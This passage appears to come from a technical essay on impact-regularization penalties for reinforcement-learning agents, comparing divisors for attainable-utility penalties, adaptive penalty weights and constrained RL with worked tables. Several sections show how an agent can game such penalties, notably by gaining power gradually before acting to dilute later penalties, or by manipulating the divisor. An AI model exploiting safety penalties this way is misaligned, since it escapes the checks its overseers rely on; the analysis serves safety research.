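| α = 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
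| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The realized rates are all within about three percentage points of their targets. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the agent with α = 15% earned as much reward as the unpenalized agent, with far fewer violations. With the same target in *Pendragon Rising*, the agent earned about a fifth less reward than the unpenalized one.

The theorem alone guaranteed very little over so few steps. If the ratings are whole numbers, an option could be 10 points more useful than the default and have a penalty of only 1, which would make λ̄ as high as 10. The allowance above α after 100 steps would then be 101 percentage points. The rates were close to target because the penalties happened to suit the step size, with λ peaking at an average of 0.49 to 0.89, depending on the setting. In a game where the ratings differed less between options, the same η might have been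 much too small.

Harm is also unusually easy to measure in the games, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the violations in every option before the agent chose. Those labels defined both the default and the loss. An agent with access to them could refuse the options with extra violations, so the experiment is good evidence that the rule can hit a target but weaker evidence that anyone would need it in such a setting.

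### Harm that nobody sees, or that happens once

Like AUP, the adaptive rule doesn't need a list of side effects in advance, but someone has to recognize harm after it happens and report it. Late reports matter less over time. If each loss arrives up to D steps late, the allowance above α grows by D/(t + 1), so a delay of 50 steps adds at most 5 percentage points after 1,000 steps. Random errors that average out to zero also matter less over time, but consistent errors don't. If a monitor misses half of all broken vases, λ settles where the reported rate is α, so the true rate is 2α.

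The default must also be harmless, which isn't always possible. For a car on a motorway, doing nothing for one step can be the most dangerous action available.

A limit on average harm also works poorly for catastrophes. With α at 0.1%, an agent that makes 10,000 decisions can cause ten disasters and still meet the target, and λ rises only after each one. With α at 0, λ never falls, but the bound still allows up to (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 fully harmful actions in total, which is 11 or 1,001 in the earlier examples. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend also monitoring individual actions for such risks.

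*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) adjusts a penalty weight using the average cost of the worst recent episodes instead of the average over all recent episodes. The weight therefore responds to occasional bad outcomes that would barely change the overall average, but not to kinds of disaster that have never happened.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* belongs to constrained reinforcement learning, a field that has long adjusted penalty weights in much the same way. The designer writes down a cost as well as a reward, and asks for the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected cost J_c stays within a limit d. During training, the agent maximizes the reward minus λ times the cost, while λ follows

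λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_c − d)).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the limit. In *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the limit applies to the power a vehicle draws. λ replaces a fixed weight on energy use and rises whenever the vehicle exceeds its power budget, so the designer sets a power limit instead of guessing the weight.

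Constrained reinforcement learning penalizes the harm itself, and the agent learns from experience which actions cause it. Overman and Bayati's penalty is a separate signal that serves as a proxy for harm when the agent chooses an action. This proxy helps if the auxiliary scores predict harm the agent has never caused before. If the designer can define and measure the harm, and can accept the agent causing some of it in training, constrained reinforcement learning is the more direct method.

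Its λ is hard to control, though. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the usual rule adjusts λ according to the accumulated excess of cost over the limit, so λ tends to rise too late and stay high too long. Costs then swing above and below the limit. They added one term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is rising, which damped the swings in simulated robots. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recompute λ from each batch of experience, using a formula that can raise the penalty before the average cost passes the limit. On the HASARD benchmark, their agent earned more reward than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while keeping its average cost within the limit.

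As in AUP, the right λ grows with the scale of the rewards, and Stooke and colleagues note that its starting value and all the step sizes have to grow too. Their solution is a divisor that rescales the cost gradient (the change that the cost would make to the agent's network) to the same size as the reward gradient, so that λ = 1 always gives the two equal influence. When they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10, the agents learned very differently without this correction and almost identically with it.

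With several limits, the designer also has to decide whether to normalize before or after adding the penalties together. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that when the combined total is divided by a single quantity, raising the λ for one limit also changes how much the others count. Standardizing the reward and each penalty separately before applying the weights made the adjustment of λ more stable.

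## The units compared as the agent becomes more able

An example with a single action shows how differently the units respond when the agent becomes more able. Suppose an agent can attain values of 10 and 20 on two auxiliary goals if it waits. An action would change these values to 12 and 19, so its raw penalty is 2 + 1 = 3. The reference action has a raw penalty of 0.3. The agent can attain a primary reward of 5 if it waits for a step, 5.5 if it takes the action, and 6 if it acts optimally. None of these choices gives any immediate reward, and γ is so close to 1 that we can ignore one step of discounting.

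| Divisor | Calculation | Penalty before λ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Reference action | 3 / 0.3 | 10 |
| Total auxiliary value | 3 / (10 + 20) | 0.1 |
| Own attainable reward | (5.5 − 5) / 5 | 0.1 |
| Inaction gap | (5.5 − 5) / (6 − 5) | 0.5 |

The largest of these penalties is 100 times the smallest, and the ratios between the units change with the agent's situation. If the ratios were fixed, the difference in size wouldn't matter, because a designer could convert λ from one unit to another, as with metres and centimetres.

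### Four changes

The next table shows the five penalties recalculated after each of four separate changes. "Differences" means every gap between two values, including the gap caused by the reference action and the inaction gap.

| Change | None | Reference action | Total auxiliary value | Own attainable reward | Inaction gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
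| All values double | 6 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Values after waiting grow tenfold, differences stay the same | 3 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Reference action becomes ten times cheaper | 3 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| All differences shrink tenfold, values after waiting stay the same | 0.3 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

When all values double, the raw penalty and every divisor double too, so the divided penalties stay the same. Turner and colleagues introduced a divisor for this purpose, because the size of the auxiliary values can be arbitrary. For example, the values double if the designer rewrites the rewards in half points. But they can also double because the agent has become twice as good at everything. Their size isn't arbitrary in that case, yet the divided penalties still don't change.

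In the next row, the auxiliary goals are worth 100 and 200 if the agent waits, and 102 and 199 if it acts. The action changes these values by the same amounts as before, but the values for waiting are ten times as large. Dividing by the total auxiliary value or by the agent's own attainable reward therefore cuts the penalty to a tenth of what it was. Turner gave this as his main reason for abandoning attainable reward as a divisor. The other two divisors are differences, so they stay the same.

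Dilution can change what the vase robot does. Suppose its charger reward counts units of stored energy, and the robot learns to store 19 units per step instead of 1 but learns nothing about mending vases. The charger goal is then worth 190 and the vase goal still 10, so the divisor rises from 20 to 200. The penalty is (10 + 19)/200 = 0.145 for the direct route and 19/200 = 0.095 for the detour. At λ = 1, the direct route now scores 0.855 and the detour 0.805, so the robot breaks the vase. Before it learned to store more energy, the direct route scored 0.45 and the detour 0.85.

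When the reference action's own unscaled penalty shrinks, only the penalty measured in reference actions changes, rising from 10 to 100. With a budget of N = 50, the action being judged used to score 0.5 − 10/50 = 0.3 more than waiting. It now scores 1.5 less than waiting, although its effects and usefulness haven't changed.

The last row could describe a controller that now acts ten times as often, with each action doing a tenth as much. Ten such actions have a total penalty of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 when the divisor is the total auxiliary value, the same as the single longer action. With the inaction gap as the divisor, their total is 10 × 0.5 = 5, ten times that of the single action. The row could also describe an action that has become milder. In that case a penalty of 0.01 is sensible, and dividing by the inaction gap makes the penalty too large.

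All four divisors give the same penalty in the third row as in the last. Every value in the third row is ten times the value in the last, and any unit that cancels changes of scale must give the same penalty for both. Such a penalty therefore can't distinguish an agent with ten times as much to lose from an action with a tenth of the effect. Only the undivided penalty differs, at 3 in the third row and 0.3 in the last.

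### The λ that stops the action

Some of these changes affect the action's usefulness as well as its penalty, so the comparison needs both. At the starting point, the action brings 0.5 more primary reward than waiting. Dividing this gain by the penalty gives the break-even λ, at which acting and waiting are equally good, counting only the penalty for this one step.

| Change | None | Reference action | Total auxiliary value | Own attainable reward | Inaction gap |
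|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.17 | 0.05 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| All values double | 0.17 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Values after waiting grow tenfold | 0.17 | 0.05 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Reference action becomes ten times cheaper | 0.17 | 0.005 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| All differences shrink tenfold | 0.17 | 0.005 | 5 | 5 | 0.1 |

The undivided penalty is the only version whose break-even λ stays the same under all four changes, even though two of them altered the penalty itself. In all four cases, the effects on the auxiliary goals and on the primary reward grow or shrink together, so the ratio between them stays the same. Dividing the penalty changes that ratio. When all values double, for example, the gain doubles but the divided penalty doesn't, so λ has to double as well.

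The undivided penalty does worse when only the auxiliary values change. If they double, its break-even λ falls to 0.08, while the break-even λ of every divided version stays the same. So whether a divisor helps depends on why the values changed. A designer's choice of units can affect the auxiliary rewards alone, but a new source of energy probably helps the agent with its task too.

Turner later said he would probably leave the divisor out, though for a different reason. The SafeLife experiments had worked without one, and he thought the added complication often wasn't worth it.

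When the divisor is the total auxiliary value, a tenfold rise in that value has the same effect on unrelated actions as cutting λ to a tenth. Designers who have carefully lowered λ to 6, just above an action's break-even value of 5, may think they have ruled that action out. If the total auxiliary value then rises tenfold, the break-even value becomes 50, and the action is worth taking even though λ is still 6.

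### One jump or many steps

The penalty for growth itself depends on how many steps the growth takes, so it does not reliably compensate for the dilution.

Suppose all of an agent's auxiliary values rise to 16 times their starting level, and that waiting at any point preserves what the agent has gained so far. In one jump, the change is 15 times the starting value, so the penalty is 15λ. If the agent instead doubles its values four times, each doubling adds an amount equal to the current divisor and costs λ, for a total of 4λ. With n equal steps in percentage terms, the total is

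λ × n × (16^(1/n) − 1),

which approaches λ ln 16, or about 2.8λ, as n grows. The same arithmetic applies when the divisor is the agent's own attainable reward.

| Number of steps | Divided by the current value | Divided by the starting value | Divided by the inaction gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 15 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 15 | 10 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 15 | 100 |

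With a fixed unit, splitting the growth into smaller steps doesn't reduce the total penalty, because the increases always add up to 15 times the starting value. Dividing by the inaction gap has the opposite effect from dividing by the current value. Each step in the inaction gap's column is the best action available, so its penalty is about λ regardless of its size, and the agent gets the smallest total penalty by growing in a single jump.

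Using a reference action as the unit doesn't necessarily prevent the discount. If the action's own unnormalized penalty rises in proportion to the agent's attainable values, splitting shrinks the penalty measured in reference actions in the same way. If the starting value equals 100 reference actions, splitting reduces the total from 1,500 to about 277. Turner's running minimum would keep it at 1,500.

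The logarithm comes from a general problem with percentages. Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia (1980), in *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?*, point out that two successive increases of 5% make 10.25%, not 10%. They prove that only one kind of measure both ignores the choice of units and adds up over successive changes. If it ignores units, it can depend only on the ratio of the new value to the old. If it also adds up, the measure H must satisfy

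H(p × q) = H(p) + H(q)

for any two ratios p and q, and the only continuous solutions are multiples of the logarithm.

Choosing a better divisor has limited benefit. If the penalty for growth depends only on the values just before and just after a step, is the same in any units, and can't be reduced by splitting the growth into smaller steps, it has to be logarithmic. The penalty for growing a millionfold is then only about five times the penalty for growing 16-fold. Dividing by the starting value avoids the logarithm only because the penalty then also depends on a value from further in the past.

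A designer could deliberately use the logarithm and penalize each auxiliary goal by |ln(Q(s,a)/Q(s,∅))|. The penalty for the 16-fold increase would then be 2.8λ, whether the agent made it in one jump or a hundred steps. As Tornqvist and colleagues show, a logarithmic change is also an ordinary difference divided by a particular average of the two values. For a jump from 1 to 16 this average is about 5.4, so the divisor is 5.4 times the starting value. The agent would have no reason to split the jump, but only because the penalty for the jump would have fallen to the total for the small steps.

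The logarithm also gives the same penalty, 0.69λ, for doubling a value as for halving it, whereas dividing by the current value gives λ for doubling and 0.5λ for halving. But the logarithmic penalty rises to 4.6λ for losing 99% of a value and is infinite for losing all of it, so an agent would never finish a task that requires ending the episode.

*On Absolute and Relative Change* (2020) describes a family of additive measures that runs from absolute change at one end to the logarithm at the other. The difference between square roots falls between the two. If the penalty is twice this difference, growth from 1 to 16 gives a total penalty of 2 × (4 − 1) = 6, however many steps it takes. But expressing the rewards in hundredths would multiply this penalty by 10, so some of the scale problem would return.

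### When the agent sees the growth coming

The 15λ penalty for a jump applies less often than it seems to, because an attainable value already includes improvements the agent could make later. In the earlier reward machine example, the upgrade doubled the points from each press but raised attainable reward only from 18 to 20. The 18 already included the benefit of upgrading later, so upgrading only brought that benefit closer.

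This limits growth in a single step. Suppose an action leads to a state worth V, all rewards are positive or zero, and the agent could still take the same action after waiting. Waiting is then worth at least γV, so the action can raise attainable value by a factor of at most 1/γ. At γ = 0.996, that is 0.4% per step. A 16-fold increase needs at least 692 steps, and its total penalty is about 2.8λ. An agent with accurate estimates therefore receives the penalty for gradual growth without having to look for a way to split its growth.

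The penalty is larger when the agent would lose an opportunity by waiting, or when its estimates had missed that opportunity. Comparing action with a longer period of inaction, as the planning agent in the gridworlds did, can also increase the measured jump in attainable utility.

The problem could hardly have appeared in those gridworlds. With auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1, the maximum value was 250, and an agent that could reach about 20 states already had values of around 238. Those values could rise by only 5%, whereas a 16-fold increase would require a starting value below 16. Bounding the auxiliary rewards therefore limits how much growth can dilute the penalty, but the limit is useful only if the agent starts close to the maximum.

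### Growing first and acting afterwards

The lower penalty for gradual growth is a more serious problem when combined with dilution. Suppose the agent's task requires 100 actions, each of which raises one auxiliary goal by 1.5 and lowers another by 1.5. Each action has a raw penalty of 3 and leaves the total auxiliary value at 30, so it is penalized 0.1λ. If the agent first grows 16-fold and the effects of the actions stay the same size, each is penalized only 3λ/480, or about 0.006λ.

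| Plan | Penalty for growing | Penalty for the 100 actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without growing | 0 | 10λ | 10λ |
| Grow in one jump, then act | 15λ | 0.6λ | 15.6λ |
| Double four times, then act | 4λ | 0.6λ | 4.6λ |
| Grow in many small steps, then act | 2.8λ | 0.6λ | 3.4λ |
| Act, then grow in many small steps | 2.8λ | 10λ | 12.8λ |

The plan with the lowest total penalty is to gain power slowly and then do the work. Gaining power may not help with the task, in which case an agent without the penalty would have no reason to do it. The penalty creates a reason, because gaining power first reduces the total by 6.6λ. Raising λ makes this reduction larger, as long as the task is still worth doing. With a divisor fixed at 30, gaining power would add 15λ and the actions 10λ in either order, so the agent would do better not to gain power.

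A logarithmic penalty doesn't remove this incentive. For small changes it is almost the same as dividing by the current value, so the 100 actions would still incur a total penalty of about 0.6λ after the growth. The agent could even grow in one jump with a penalty of 2.8λ.

### Freezing the divisor

The simplest fix is to measure the total auxiliary value once, after the agent has learned it, and keep using that number. In the running example, the divisor stays at 30, so when the values after waiting grow tenfold, the action's penalty is still 3/30 = 0.1. Splitting a 16-fold increase also no longer helps.

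A frozen divisor has the same effect as an undivided penalty with a smaller λ. It gives the designer a sensible starting value for λ, but it can't adapt afterwards, and this causes three problems.

- In a new environment where all auxiliary values and differences are ten times larger, every penalty is ten times larger too. The designer has to measure the divisor again, and must decide whether the increase came from the environment or from power the agent has gained.
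- If the agent's total falls from 30 to 3, destroying everything that remains costs only 0.1λ. With the current value as the divisor, it would cost λ.
- After a 16-fold increase, ending the episode removes 480 points of attainable value and costs 16λ. At λ = 0.67, that is a penalty of 10.7 for finishing a task worth 1 point, so the agent never finishes.

Dividing by the lowest total so far, like Turner's running minimum for the reference action, would fix the second problem. But if the total fell temporarily from 30 to 3, the agent would become ten times as cautious permanently.

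Dividing by a value that lags behind the current one is a compromise, but the agent can avoid most of the added penalty by growing more slowly. Suppose the divisor is the value from ten steps earlier (or the starting value during the first ten steps). Growing 16-fold over 100 steps then incurs a penalty of about 3.7λ, compared with 2.8λ when the divisor is the current value. Spreading the same growth over 1,000 steps reduces the penalty to about 2.9λ. If the lag is longer, the agent has to grow more slowly still to get the same reduction.

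### The five requirements

A good unit should cancel arbitrary scales, stay well above zero, let λ transfer between environments, remain sensible as the agent's abilities change, and resist manipulation by the agent. The table shows how well each unit meets these requirements when the agent measures it in the current state, without safeguards.

| Divisor | Arbitrary scales | Distance from zero | Transfer of λ | Growing ability | Manipulation |
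|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | stay in the penalty | no divisor to reach zero | needs auxiliary values of similar size | keeps the price of a given change | no divisor to move |
| Reference action | cancels a common factor and constants | can reach zero | needs reference costs that match other costs | fails if the reference action alone becomes cheaper | agent can make the reference action costlier |
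| Total auxiliary value | cancels a common factor but not constants | positive if all rewards are, but small near the end of an episode | one λ worked in five similar gridworlds | dilutes penalties | agent can grow |
| Own attainable reward | cancels a factor in the penalty but not constants | small when prospects are poor | needs similar attainable rewards | dilutes penalties | agent can grow |
| Inaction gap | cancels a factor in the penalty and constants | zero when waiting is optimal | depends on the length of the task | charges the same for every best step | agent can open up a better option or restrict its own future actions |

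No unit calculated only from current values can fully meet the first two requirements. Suppose all the values in some state are equal. Subtracting the same constant from each makes them all 0, and this must leave the unit unchanged. Doubling the values must double the unit, but doubling 0 gives 0, so the unit must be 0 in that state. The reference action and the inaction gap are unaffected by added constants and can therefore be 0. The total auxiliary value stays above 0 as long as the rewards are positive, but adding a constant weakens its penalties.

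A large total is a safe divisor because small differences between actions hardly affect it, so they don't bring it close to zero. For the same reason, any growth in the total dilutes the penalty for a particular loss, even if the growth is unrelated to that loss.

In all the versions, λ has to be adjusted to the scale of the primary reward. This includes the two whose divisors are built from the agent's own reward, because a constant that multiplies the reward cancels within the penalty but still scales the reward term.

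The raw penalty can also fall because the agent has learned to reverse an action's effects on its own goals, as with the demolished house, and no divisor reliably corrects for this. If the divisor is the total auxiliary value, the scaled penalty falls too. If it is the penalty of a reference action, the scaled penalty stays at 10 only if the agent becomes equally good at reversing the reference action, which is unrelated to the harm done by demolishing the house.
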